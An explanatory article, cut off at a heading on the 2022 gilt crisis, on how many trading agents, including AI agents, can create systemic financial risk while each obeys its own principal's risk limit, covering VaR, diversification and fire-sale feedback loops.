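# Systemic risk from many agents that each stay within their own principal's risk tolerance

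## What does it mean for an agent to stay within its principal's risk tolerance?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a country's banking sector, fails or stops serving the people who depend on it. It can build up even when every participant takes only risks that it, or the person it works for, has accepted. The problem arises wherever many agents, human or artificial, make decisions on behalf of others, each under its own limit.

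Suppose that 1,000 trading agents each manage $1 million for a different investor, and every investor instructs their agent to keep the chance of losing more than $100,000 in any one year to at most 1%. If every agent obeys, uses its whole allowance and estimates its risks correctly, an average of ten investors a year will lose more than $100,000. That average is the same whether about ten unconnected accounts lose that much every year or all 1,000 do so together about once a century. Checking any one agent against its instruction will not show which pattern to expect, although the difference matters greatly to everyone else in the market.

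The investors in this example are principals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and an agent is whoever or whatever acts for them, such as a broker, a fund manager or a trading program. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses "agent" just as broadly, for people and organisations as well as software. A third party is anyone who bears a consequence of an agent's action without being its principal. A company that cannot sell new shares because the market has collapsed is a third party to all 1,000 agents. Each investor is also a third party to the 999 agents that act for other investors.

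### An attitude and a rule

Risk tolerance is how much risk of loss a principal is willing to accept for itself. Nobody can check an order against an attitude, which is often vague, so the principal, or a firm acting for it, translates it into a per-principal limit, a rule that caps the risk one agent may take. Whoever sets or checks the limit looks only at that agent's principal. For example, a limit might allow at most a 1% chance a year of losing more than $100,000.

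The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, makes the same distinction for banks and insurers in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Risk appetite is the level and type of risk that an institution is willing to assume, and risk limits are the quantities that allocate it to business lines and particular kinds of risk. The FSB avoids the word "tolerance" because writers use it with slightly different meanings. It also distinguishes risk capacity, which is the most risk that an institution could take on before breaching its capital, liquidity and other constraints. For example, one of the 1,000 investors might be able to survive a loss of $400,000 but be unwilling to risk more than $100,000.

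### What the usual limits measure

Four kinds of limit are common, and each requires different information to apply. A position limit caps how much of one asset the agent may hold, say $200,000 of any one company's shares. Checking it requires little more than a list of the account's holdings. A loss limit requires the agent to stop trading, or to sell, once the account has lost a set amount, say $80,000 since January, so checking it requires the account's own results.

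A leverage limit caps the ratio between the assets in the account and the principal's own money in it. With a cap of 2 and $1 million of the principal's money, the agent can borrow another $1 million and hold $2 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $1.8 million, and subtracting the $1 million debt leaves the principal with $800,000. The ratio is now 2.25, so the account is over its limit even though the agent has not made another trade.

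The last kind caps value at risk (VaR), the loss that an account exceeds only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The one-year 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the year's loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. The investors' instruction is therefore a VaR limit of $100,000. Applying it requires a list of the account's holdings and a statistical estimate, usually from past prices, of how far they may fall and how much they tend to fall together.

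A companion measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss across the worst outcomes, here the worst 1%. An example with two hypothetical agents shows why it is useful.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 94% of years | gains $60,000 | gains $60,000 |
| 5% of years | loses $100,000 | loses $100,000 |
| 1% of years | loses $200,000 | loses $900,000 |
| **99% VaR** | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Expected shortfall, worst 1%** | $200,000 | $900,000 |

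Both agents comply, because each has exactly a 1% probability of losing more than $100,000. Yet agent B's bad year nearly wipes out its principal, who may well feel that the agent technically obeyed the limit but went far beyond what she could tolerate. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, defines VaR as "a measure of the worst expected loss" at a chosen confidence level. That phrase is easy to misread, because either account can lose far more than $100,000. Expected shortfall does distinguish the two agents, and the committee has moved its market-risk rules to it.

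### What the limits leave out

Every number in that table describes a single account. With 1,000 copies of agent A, the table would be the same whether or not their bad years coincided, because it doesn't include other agents' holdings. The FSB asks institutions to consider how their risks interact, but it means interactions within and across their own business lines. It also advises against basing limits strictly on comparison with peers. A bank can follow all of this advice without knowing what positions other banks hold.

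Limits also largely treat prices as unaffected by the agents' own trading. Say each of the 1,000 agents holds $200,000 of the same company's shares, and $40 million of those shares change hands on an ordinary day. One agent can sell within minutes and hardly move the price. If all of them try to sell at once, they have $200 million to sell, equal to five ordinary days' trading, and will probably find buyers only at much lower prices. Each agent has liquidity, the ability to trade an amount quickly without moving the price much, only as long as the others do not need it too. The limits themselves may cause the agents to sell together, since a fall in price that breaches one account's loss or leverage limit will also breach those of similar accounts.

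The Basel Committee accounts for the time it takes to exit a position by using a "liquidity horizon", the time a bank would need in a stressed market to sell or hedge the position without materially moving prices. But the horizon is an assumed input, and the actual time depends on how many others are selling.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also survives in a UK version, comes closer to addressing the problem. Under Article 15, firms that trade by algorithm must base their market and credit risk limits on, among other things, their own capital, trading strategy and "risk tolerance", and must adjust those limits as the market impact of orders changes with price and liquidity levels. A firm that does so will tighten its limits when liquidity falls, which happens partly because other firms withdraw. Its limits therefore reflect some information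 about other firms, but only after those firms have begun to withdraw. The article does not require the firm to consider what its rivals would do in the next market fall.

Losses outside the account do not enter these measures. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide whether to incur it. Pollution is the standard example, and scholars at NYU Stern, New York University's business school, apply the concept to banks. They argue that each bank manages its own risk without considering what it adds to the risk of the system, so an unregulated economy will probably carry too much systemic risk.

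*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) models this externality by assuming that the wider economy suffers when the financial sector as a whole has too little capital. The assumption is plausible, and it implies that a bank's loss harms outsiders most when other banks are also short of capital, which nobody can see from one bank's books. The paper criticises rules such as the Basel capital requirements for limiting each institution's risk "seen in isolation". The FSB's guidance does tell boards to weigh the interests of depositors, policyholders and shareholders, who all have claims on the firm. That list doesn't cover people without such claims, such as a shopkeeper who cannot renew a loan because every bank is cutting back at the same time.

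Official definitions of systemic risk centre on this wider harm. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the FSB how to tell which institutions matter to the system. Their reply, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), describes systemic risk as "a risk of disruption to financial services" that stems from damage to all or parts of the financial system, according to the trade publication Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance*. Darius and colleagues extend the idea beyond finance to any combination of people and technology whose impairment could seriously damage social values, assets or goods. They add that a system can behave badly even when its components behave well.

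### Sound firms and a sound system

Supervisors describe that gap by distinguishing microprudential supervision, which concerns the soundness of each firm, from macroprudential supervision, which concerns the soundness of the system as a whole. Clement (2010), in *The term “macroprudential”*, searched the archives of the BIS, a bank for central banks, for the second word and found its earliest use there in the minutes of a June 1979 meeting on international bank lending. A Bank of England paper from that October gave an example similar to the 1,000 agents, in which each bank's lending growth may look sustainable when total lending growth is not. Officials then removed a reference to the "macro-prudential view" from a draft public statement because some of them feared it would make the supervisors' work look inadequate. The word did not appear in a public document until 1986.

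In September 2000, Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, sharply defined the distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) asked banking supervisors to think of the financial system as a portfolio in which each institution is one security. The microprudential supervisor gives each institution equal and separate weight and tries to keep it from failing, chiefly to protect depositors. The macroprudential supervisor tries to limit the damage that financial distress does to the economy, and so looks at the whole portfolio and worries most about institutions that fail together.

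The two views call for different tolerances. Crockett argued that the acceptable probability of a systemic crisis is lower than that of distress at any single institution, because a systemic crisis costs so much more. For the 1,000 agents, a 1% chance that one investor loses heavily may be reasonable, but a 1% chance that they all do may be far too high. Each investor has decided what risk to accept for herself, but nobody has asked anyone what risk of them all losing heavily is acceptable.

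The two views also differ on what causes market conditions. In the microprudential view, conditions are what Crockett calls "exogenous", meaning they come to each firm from outside. In the macroprudential view they are "endogenous", meaning the firms collectively produce them. Crockett gives the example of a recession, when it is sensible for a single bank to tighten its lending standards. If all banks do so, the economy weakens further and the loans already on their books get worse. Each bank is being prudent, but it is a fallacy of composition to infer that the banks together are being prudent.

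Crockett rejected the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He thought this was too strict a requirement, because a system can survive occasional failures and loses market discipline if supervisors try to prevent every one. He also thought it was insufficient, because the way each institution pursues its own soundness affects the others. He described his two definitions as intentionally stylised ends of a spectrum, and said they differed much more in aims and in assumptions about cause than in tools. On that reading, a VaR limit is microprudential only when whoever sets it considers a single principal.

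### Rogue agents, faulty agents and collusion

Many controls guard against rogue or faulty agents. A rogue agent ignores its principal's instructions, like a trader who deals in a market that his firm has closed to him. A faulty agent tries to follow them but fails because of a bug or a bad model. Article 15 of the European Commission's regulation covers both. It requires firms to block orders from traders who lack permission for the instrument, keep unusually large orders out of the order book, and fit throttles that disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff re-enables it. These controls could all fail to stop the 1,000 agents, which can do all their damage with orders of ordinary size that their principals have authorised.

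In collusion, agents coordinate, openly or tacitly, to gain at the expense of others. In a scenario of an electricity grid with AI trading agents, Darius and colleagues list tacit collusion separately from herding, in which many agents take the same action because they copy one another or reason alike from the same information. They are right to separate the two, because colluding sellers profit from their joint conduct, whereas the 1,000 investors may all lose by theirs, even if their agents never exchanged a message.

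This problem is harder to distinguish from a faulty agent when the agents share a model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, extend the idea of model risk, the harm a firm suffers when it acts on a model's incorrect or misused outputs, to many firms whose AI agents run on the same underlying model. A single fault in that model becomes a common shock, one event that hits many agents at the same time. They call such risk "systematic", meaning that it is shared and does not shrink as the number of agents grows, and argue that this makes it systemic. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how such a failure could unfold but not how likely it is. It also starts from harmful actions by the agents themselves, whereas the 1,000 agents can get into trouble without any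 fault, because a sound model consulted about one account at a time can produce the same sound recommendation to sell for every one of them.

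## How can many acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one?

A per-principal limit caps how often one agent may lose heavily, but not how often many agents do so in the same year. If a failure is any loss of more than $100,000, the 1,000 investors' 1% limits allow an average of ten failures a year. This average is the sum of the agents' individual probabilities of failure, so it stays the same however closely their losses are linked.

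The spread around that average depends entirely on how the agents' failures are linked. If failures are statistically independent, between 4 and 16 agents fail in more than 95% of years. If instead a single common shock ruins either every account or none, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do. The table also shows two intermediate patterns, and its last row gives the highest probabilities that the limits permit.

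| How failures coincide | Average a year | Chance of 50 or more | Chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | under one in a billion billion | practically zero |
| One year in 20 is bad, and each agent then has a 20% chance of failing | 10 | 5% | practically zero |
| In 2% of years a random half of the agents fail | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| All fail together or none does | 10 | 1% | 1% |
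| **Most that the limits permit** | 10 | 20% | 2% |

Experience is a poor guide to which row applies. If all the agents fail together or not at all, there is an 82% chance of no failures in 20 years. A supervisor who saw no failures in that time would probably conclude that the agents were more careful than their instructions required.

### What the limits do guarantee

The last row of the table comes from Markov's inequality. If more than 2% of years had 500 or more failures, those years alone would push the average above 10 failures a year, which the limits rule out. So the chance of 500 or more failures in a year is at most 10/500, or 2%, however the agents are linked. The bound can't be tightened without more information, because the pattern in which a random half of the agents fail in 2% of years reaches it exactly, while giving each agent a failure chance of 2% × ½ = 1%.

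This guarantee is real, but strengthening it requires much stricter individual limits. Suppose a regulator wants the chance of 500 or more failures to be at most 0.1% and can only change the individual limits. To be sure of the result, she would have to cut each investor's allowed risk from 1% to 0.05%, even for investors who are happy with 1%. If their failures were in fact independent, the cut would be unnecessary, because the chance of 500 or more failures would already be below 0.1%.

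The guarantee also holds only if the agents' actions don't change the 1%. If 1,000 agents trading alike raised each account's chance of failure to 5%, the average number of failures would be 50 a year, and the bound on the chance of 500 or more failures would rise to 10%. Each agent might still appear to comply, because its estimate of 1% came from a market in which the others behaved differently.

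### Why more agents do not dilute a shared risk

A large population does dilute independent risks. Let σ be the standard deviation of one account's loss, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two accounts, which is 0 when they have no tendency to move together and 1 when they move in lockstep. The variance of the sum of N losses contains N terms of σ² and one term of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss:

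σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

With σ = 10 (in thousands of dollars), N = 1,000 and ρ = 0, the variance of the average loss is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about $316. With ρ = 0.1, the variance is 10.09 and the standard deviation is about $3,176, ten times as much and about the same as for ten independent accounts. Even increasing the number of accounts to a million would only lower the standard deviation to about $3,162.

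Variance treats unusually good and unusually bad years alike, so it is a poor measure of how bad the worst ones are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for expected shortfall, which at level τ is the average loss in the worst 1 − τ of outcomes (the worst 5% when τ = 0.95). In their model, agent k's loss is aₖJ + ξₖ. The common shock J equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The agent's exposure to the shock is aₖ, and exposures average 1 across a large population. The agent's own loss, ξₖ, has mean μ and finite variance, and is independent of the shock and of other agents' own losses.

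Under the theorem, the expected shortfall of the agents' average loss approaches Mp/(1 − τ) + μ as the number of agents grows, if p is at most 1 − τ. The proof takes three steps.

1. By the law of large numbers, the agents' own losses average out to μ. The average loss per agent therefore approaches M + μ if the shock occurs and μ if it does not.
2. Expected shortfall approaches its value for that simpler, two-outcome loss. It is the highest average loss over any set of outcomes with total probability 1 − τ. If two losses differ by δ on average, their averages over such a set can differ by at most δ/(1 − τ), and here δ shrinks to zero as agents join.
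3. In the two-outcome case, the shock fills a fraction p/(1 − τ) of the worst outcomes, and the rest are ordinary years with a loss of μ. The average across them is μ plus M times that fraction, which is the stated result.

If M = 100, p = 1% and τ = 0.95, with no other losses, the shock fills one-fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes. The expected shortfall is therefore 20, although the expected loss is only 1. Adding more agents cannot lower that 20. If each agent also has an independent 1% chance of losing another 100, a single agent's expected shortfall is 40, while that of the average loss across a very large population approaches 21. The reduction comes from the independent losses, whose contribution falls from 20 toward 1.

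The mathematics is sound, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that it is the counterpart of results that Vasicek and Gordy published in 2002 and 2003 on large loan portfolios. Its application is less certain, because the size and probability of the shock are not estimates for any real market. Similar AI models are one possible source of such a shock, but Nagaraj and Lee also show that a floor can exist when every agent runs a different model and the agents' shocks are independent. This happens if the agents respond to one another more strongly in some conditions than in others, which gives them a common factor they did not start with.

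### Why the harm can grow faster than the number of failures

If harm to third parties were proportional to the number of failures, the links between agents would not affect the average harm. The average would be the harm from ten failures a year, and a patient enough society might not care whether it suffered a little harm every year or a great deal once a century.

Harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If 10 of 1,000 brokers fail, their customers can move to the other 990, but if all 1,000 fail, no broker is left to take them. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, examines the effects of systemic crises that impose costs beyond those of the individual failures, for example because banks lose more on their assets when they all have to liquidate at once. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2012), in *Inefficient Diversification*, cite work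 by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden in which joint failures slow the financial system's recovery.

Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten in the same year do 100. If the 1,000 agents fail independently, they cause about 110 units of harm a year on average. If they all fail together or not at all, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000,000 units, which averages 10,000 a year. Every investor faces the same risk in both cases, but the average harm to everyone else is about 90 times greater in the second.

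Harm can also level off as failures accumulate. If one failure closed a market for a week and further failures added no harm, independent failures would be worse than clustered ones, because at least one of 1,000 independent agents would fail almost every year, while agents that failed only together would close the market about once a century. So clustering isn't always worse for third parties; it depends on whether later failures do more damage than the first.

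### The regulator's dilemma

Agents can become correlated through ordinary prudence. The standard way to reduce one's own risk is to diversify, spreading money over several assets so that no single loss is ruinous. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many officials expected this to protect the system too. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2002 that properly dispersed risk was less likely to produce cascading failures. In 2009, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued that firms' individual diversification had left the system with too little diversity.

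Wagner's model shows how both statements could be reasonable. It has two banks and two assets with independent returns. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020) work out the probabilities for any mix of the two assets in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* Suppose each asset is equally likely to end up worth anything from $0 to $100. Each bank starts with at most $100 of assets and fails if they end up worth less than $10. Each bank can hold only its own asset, put a quarter of its money into the other bank's asset, or split its money evenly between the two.

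| | Own asset only | 75/25 split | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2.7% | 2% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 1.3% | 2% |

Diversifying fully cuts each bank's chance of failure from 10% to 2%, because a good result for one asset can now offset a bad result for the other. However, the two banks then hold identical portfolios, so they can only fail together, and the chance of both failing doubles from 1% to 2%. A supervisor who checked each bank separately would see only that each had become safer.

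In this example, not diversifying at all has a lower expected cost than full diversification only if a joint failure costs more than 18 times as much as a single one. But if a joint failure costs more than twice as much as a single one, moving at least slightly away from the even split reduces the expected cost, and if it costs more than four times as much, a 75/25 split is better than an even one. This agrees with Wagner's general conclusion that full diversification is no longer desirable when systemic crises bring additional costs. Wagner adds that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low, although the example suggests that the additional costs would have to be very large.

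Beale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). The dilemma is that a regulator who encourages each bank to hold the portfolio that is safest for that bank may make it more likely that many banks fail at once.

Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi show that the dilemma can arise even when the banks do not harm one another. In the simplest version of their model, a depositor keeps money in both of two banks, and each bank wants only to minimise its own chance of failure. The depositor is risk-averse, so losing money at both banks hurts her more than twice as much as losing it at one. She would therefore accept a few more single failures to avoid some joint ones. The banks ignore this preference, and depositors cannot make them consider it because they cannot write the choice of portfolio into their contracts. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi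 prove that banks in the full model choose complete diversification under certain conditions, including high enough long-term returns, and that the outcome is then inefficient. If the depositor were indifferent to risk, she would care only about the expected number of failures, and the conflict would disappear.

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute his conclusion. Banks and regulators commonly measure risk by VaR, and at the high confidence levels they use, diversification over a wide range of mixes lowers each bank's VaR. Cadenas and colleagues then measure the system's risk by adding the two banks' positions together. The chance of a combined shortfall is 2% whether both banks hold only their own assets or both split them evenly, so on this measure diversification does not make the system riskier. But adding the positions together lets one bank's surplus cover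 the other's deficit, which would be right only if the banks merged or had each promised to rescue the other. Otherwise a depositor at a failed bank has no claim on the other bank's surplus, and the chance of joint failure is closer to what third parties care about. The objection still usefully shows that a regulator who relies on VaR could sincerely encourage the behaviour that Wagner warns against.

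Private incentives can make agents either more diverse or more alike. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi describe a later paper by Wagner in which investors who expect to lose more if they have to sell alongside others deliberately choose different portfolios, giving up some diversification. Acharya and Yorulmazer, by contrast, model banks that prefer to fail together, and so make themselves more alike, because the government is then more likely to bail them out.

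### When diversification helps the system

The dilemma depends on the banks sharing a small pool of assets. If each bank instead splits its money evenly between two independent assets that the other does not hold, each bank's chance of failure is again 2%, but the chance that both fail is now 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. Both chances are far lower than without diversification. Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi prove more generally that, in their model, full diversification is efficient when the banks' assets do not overlap. For the 1,000 agents, this would mean each holding many assets, but not the same ones as the others. How far they can do this depends on how many truly independent assets exist, and in a severe recession there may be very few.

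Diversification also does less harm to the system when the institutions are already alike. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, a 2020 survey, finds that diversification can raise the chance of joint default if the banks held different assets to begin with. In one example in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019), every institution divides its money among the available assets in the same proportions. The system is then most stable when those shared proportions are equal across assets, since the institutions have no diversity left to lose.

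The most serious challenge to Wagner's conclusion is that one bank's failure can cause others. Frey and Hledik (2018), in *Diversification and Systemic Risk*, simulated 100 banks that lend to one another. Each bank's other assets were a mixture of its own project and a portfolio of every bank's projects, and more diversification meant a larger share in the portfolio. They drew 500 sets of returns for each of 1,000 random lending networks, and counted a systemic crisis whenever more than 20% of the banks defaulted. More diversification consistently made a crisis less likely, even though it made the banks' returns more alike. This was because diversification made initial defaults less likely, and a few of those were often enough to bring down nearly the whole network.

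The two-bank table can reproduce this reversal. Suppose that one bank's failure always brings down the other. Without diversification, both then fail with probability 19%, the sum of the 18% and the 1%, while with an even split the probability remains 2%. An even split makes joint failure less likely whenever a single failure spreads more than about one time in 18. Wagner's result is therefore fragile where institutions depend heavily on one another's solvency. Frey and Hledik's result probably overstates the benefit of diversification, because they assume that lenders recover nothing from a bank that defaults, which helps failures to spread. Wagner's case is closer to that of the 1,000 trading agents, who owe one another nothing, at least until their trading begins to move prices.

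Spreading loans over more borrowers is a different kind of diversification, and its effects also depend on circumstances. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* finds that denser links between banks make the system more stable when shocks are small but spread the damage when shocks are large enough. In the 2020 survey's example, an intermediate number of counterparties is dangerous. With four, each bank has enough links for defaults to spread widely, and each exposure is still large enough for one default to bankrupt it. With more counterparties, each exposure becomes small enough to survive. Correlated investments undo some of this protection, because a bank may have to absorb a counterparty's default just when its own assets have lost value.

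Diversification can also make a bank more likely to fail when the average outcome is too low for it to survive. Suppose each bank in the two-bank example fails below $60 instead of $10, while each asset is still worth $50 on average. Splitting the money evenly now raises each bank's chance of failure from 60% to 68%, because the bank needs an unusually good result and diversification makes one less likely. *Diversification and Financial Stability* (Tasca and Battiston, 2014) finds the same effect in a model where banks do not know whether the economy is heading up or down. Diversified portfolios follow the general trend more closely, which protects banks in good times and hurts them in bad ones. An intermediate level of diversification is therefore best, and the best level is lower for society than for an individual bank because limited liability caps the bank's own losses but not the losses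 its failure causes for others.

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models funds whose distress spreads through the assets they share. As each fund's diversification rose to 5–10% of the maximum, the system became markedly less stable, because the funds then shared enough holdings for distress to spread between them. Further diversification generally reduced systemic risk, except in the simulations with high leverage. Highly leveraged funds can absorb only a small fall in prices before they have to sell.

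## How can obeying a risk limit make a crisis worse?

A fall in price can push many of the 1,000 agents over their limits at once, and their sales can then lower the price enough to breach more limits. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, call the result endogenous risk, the risk that a financial system adds to shocks from outside. Bad news may start a fall in prices, but how far they fall also depends on how traders react, including by selling to obey their limits.

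### The selling loop

A leverage limit is the simplest example. Suppose an agent buys $100 of shares with $10 of its principal's money (its equity) and $90 of debt, and its limit caps assets at 10 times equity.

1. Bad news lowers the share price by 1%. The shares are now worth $99 and the debt is still $90, so the equity is $9.
2. The ratio rises to 11, which breaches the limit.
3. With $9 of equity, the agent may hold only $90 of shares. It sells $9 worth, about 9% of its holding, and uses the proceeds to repay debt.
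4. Other agents with similar accounts do the same. Their combined sales lower the price again, which puts all of them back over the limit.

Suppose the price falls by γ% when the agents together sell 1% of their holdings. Each 1% fall makes them sell about 9%, which lowers the price by a further 9γ%. The loop gain, the ratio of each further fall to the fall that forced the selling, is therefore about 9γ. An initial 1% fall leads to a total fall of 1% × (1 + 9γ + (9γ)² + …), which equals 1%/(1 − 9γ) if 9γ is less than 1.

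If γ = 0.05, the loop gain is 0.45. The price falls by 1%, then 0.45%, then 0.2% and so on, for a total of about 1.8%. If γ = 0.12, the gain is 1.08, so each fall is larger than the one before and the price does not settle.

That second result depends on the gain staying constant. If every sale of 1% of the *original* holdings lowers the price by the same amount, the agents have less to sell in each round, and the price stops falling once it is down 6% to 7%. By then, 1% of bad news has caused the agents to sell nearly half of their shares and lose about half of their equity. If buyers withdraw as the price falls, γ rises and the damage is greater.

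Leverage matters as much as price impact. An agent that keeps its leverage ratio at L must sell about (L − 1)% of its holding after a 1% fall. With γ = 0.05, the formula gives a total fall of 1.25% if every agent's ratio is 5, and 20% if it is 20.

No single agent can detect this by studying its own trades. If an agent has a thousandth of the holdings and γ = 0.05, the feedback gain from its own sales is only 0.00045, so it would expect a 1% shock from bad news to lower the price by 1.00045%. Even when γ = 0.12 and the price cannot settle, its own gain is only about 0.001. Its calculation is correct for its own sales but omits those of the other 999 agents. Refusing to sell would barely affect the price and would breach its principal's limit.

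A VaR limit adds another reason to sell. If an agent's VaR may not exceed its equity, and it estimates its VaR at 10 cents per dollar of assets, it can hold assets worth 10 times its equity. Suppose the 1% fall also leads it to raise that estimate to 11 cents. Its $9 of equity now supports only about $82 of shares, so it must sell about 17% of its holding rather than 9%. In calm periods, estimated risk falls, so agents can borrow more and enter the next downturn with more to sell.

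Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare such feedback to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and soon closed for more than 18 months. As the bridge swayed, everyone on it adjusted their stance together, which made it sway more. In tests, the movement grew only slightly with each extra pedestrian up to 156, but increased sharply with ten more. A market can likewise seem safe for years while leverage builds, because the feedback does little harm until its gain approaches 1.

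### How capital changes the effect of a VaR limit

Danielsson and colleagues build a model to isolate the effect of VaR limits. Its financial institutions are indifferent to risk and maximise profit, but each must keep its VaR no higher than its capital. They trade with "value investors", who buy more as the price falls and whose demand also varies at random. Everyone correctly anticipates how volatile prices will be. The VaR limit is therefore the only reason the institutions act as if they were averse to risk.

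The effect depends on how much capital the institutions have. When they have plenty, they buy as the price dips, and volatility stays below the 40% a year that the random demand alone would produce. When capital runs low, a fall in price reduces it further and raises measured risk, so the institutions sell, and volatility rises far above 40%. Assets with nothing else in common begin to fall together, because the same institutions are selling them all. An investor who diversified across those assets therefore loses much of the protection during a crisis.

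In one simulation, the same sequence of outside shocks produced a larger rise and then a larger crash in a market with the constrained institutions than in a market without them. This doesn't show what would happen if the institutions stayed but had no limits. Earlier simulations by Danielsson, Zigrand and Shin do compare markets with and without risk regulation. With regulation, prices and liquidity were lower and volatility was higher, especially in crises. The 2013 model is only roughly calibrated to the daily returns of risky shares, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

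The model may also explain why ordinary risk estimates give little warning of a crisis. Most of them ignore how firms' trading affects prices. Danielsson and colleagues think ignoring this effect does little harm on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but the other 0.1% matter most for financial stability. Estimates based on calm prices will be too low before a crisis. During the crisis, estimates based on crisis prices will be too high, which prompts firms to sell even more.

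### Margin spirals

Lenders set limits too. A trader who borrows to buy a security must pay part of the price, called the margin, with its own money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, model speculators who buy from customers in a hurry to sell and hold the securities until other customers arrive. Each lender sets the margin to cover the VaR of the position. The speculators cannot raise new capital in time.

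Two spirals can follow, and they reinforce each other. In a loss spiral, speculators lose money on what they already hold and sell some of it, which lowers the price and causes further losses. In a margin spiral, the price moves sharply, lenders demand more margin, and speculators have to sell even if they have lost nothing. In October 1987, for example, the margin on S&P 500 futures rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract, so a trader with $150,000 could support only 10 contracts, down from 30.

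In a numerical example, speculators have $900 and a security's true value is $120. Lenders see only its price, which was recently $130. Under a simplified version of their rule, they require a margin of about $23 a share when the price is steady, plus about 70 cents for every dollar the price moves. The price can settle at $120, or at about $94, where margins are high and few speculators can buy. If the speculators first lose $150 elsewhere, the price can settle only far below $120, so a small loss can cause a sudden collapse.

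The result depends on what lenders know. If they know an asset's true value and expect the price to return to it soon, a price below that value makes a purchase safer to finance, because the expected recovery cushions further losses. They then lower the margin, which steadies the market. Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that real lenders mostly base margins on past price movements and so behave more like uninformed lenders. They cite the losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 as another case in which traders' funding drove prices more than news did.

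### Selling because others may sell

Traders may also sell before they reach any limit. *Market Risk with Interdependent Choice* (Morris and Shin, 2000) models a large number of traders who hold identical amounts of an asset and have slightly different information about its fundamental value. Each must choose whether to sell now for $1 or hold, without seeing what the others choose. The more traders sell, the less the asset is worth to those who hold. If everyone else sells, its final value drops to about 37% of what it would have been if nobody had sold.

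When the private information is very precise, traders hold only if they expect the asset to be worth at least about $1.65 when nobody sells. A trader at that threshold doesn't know how many others are just above or just below it, so on average she expects half of them to sell. Suppose the asset would be worth $1.49 if everyone held it. Each trader then sells for $1, because holding while everyone else sold would leave her with only about 55 cents. They would all have been better off if everyone had held, but no trader could make the others hold.

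The model contains no risk limits, so it supports only the broader claim that traders with short horizons can reinforce one another's selling. Every seller in the model also receives $1 however many others are selling, which makes selling early unrealistically attractive. Risk limits would probably make the selling worse, because a trader who knows that others are close to their limits has more reason to expect them to sell.

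Morris and Shin apply the argument to the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen on 7 and 8 October 1998. Many hedge funds and banks had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and had to buy yen back to close these trades. Over that week the dollar lost roughly 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. This suggests that the unwinding of a crowded trade mattered more than general bad news about the dollar, but it doesn't show how much of the selling came from formal limits.

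### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a way to follow a principal's instruction not to lose more than a set amount. The standard tool for this is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Options covering long periods or particular portfolios were often unavailable, so managers imitated them by selling shares or share-index futures as prices fell and buying as prices rose. This method works well for one investor if she can always sell near the latest price.

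The US government's Brady Commission, reporting in 1988, blamed such strategies for much of the size and speed of the October 1987 crash. Danielsson and Shin report that about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value, followed formal portfolio insurance programmes. The market fell around 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. According to their models, insurers should have sold about $12 billion in response, but they sold only about $4 billion, partly because many of them adjusted their portfolios just once a day. They therefore entered Monday with roughly $8 billion still to sell, and that day the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%.

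Critics doubted that portfolio insurance could explain so large a fall. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that month, including many where such programmes were rare. Also, if $100 billion was 3% of the market, the unsold $8 billion was only about a quarter of 1% of it, so selling it would have needed an extraordinary price impact to cause a 22.6% fall by itself.

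Other sellers could account for some of this gap. Danielsson and Shin think the $100 billion almost certainly understates the selling pressure, because many investors used informal equivalents, such as orders to sell if the price fell to a certain level. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also cite work by Gennotte and Leland, in which traders who do not know how much of the selling comes from portfolio insurance may take a mechanical sale as a sign of bad news and refuse to buy. Portfolio insurance most plausibly amplified a fall that had other causes, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

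### The UK gilt crisis of 2022

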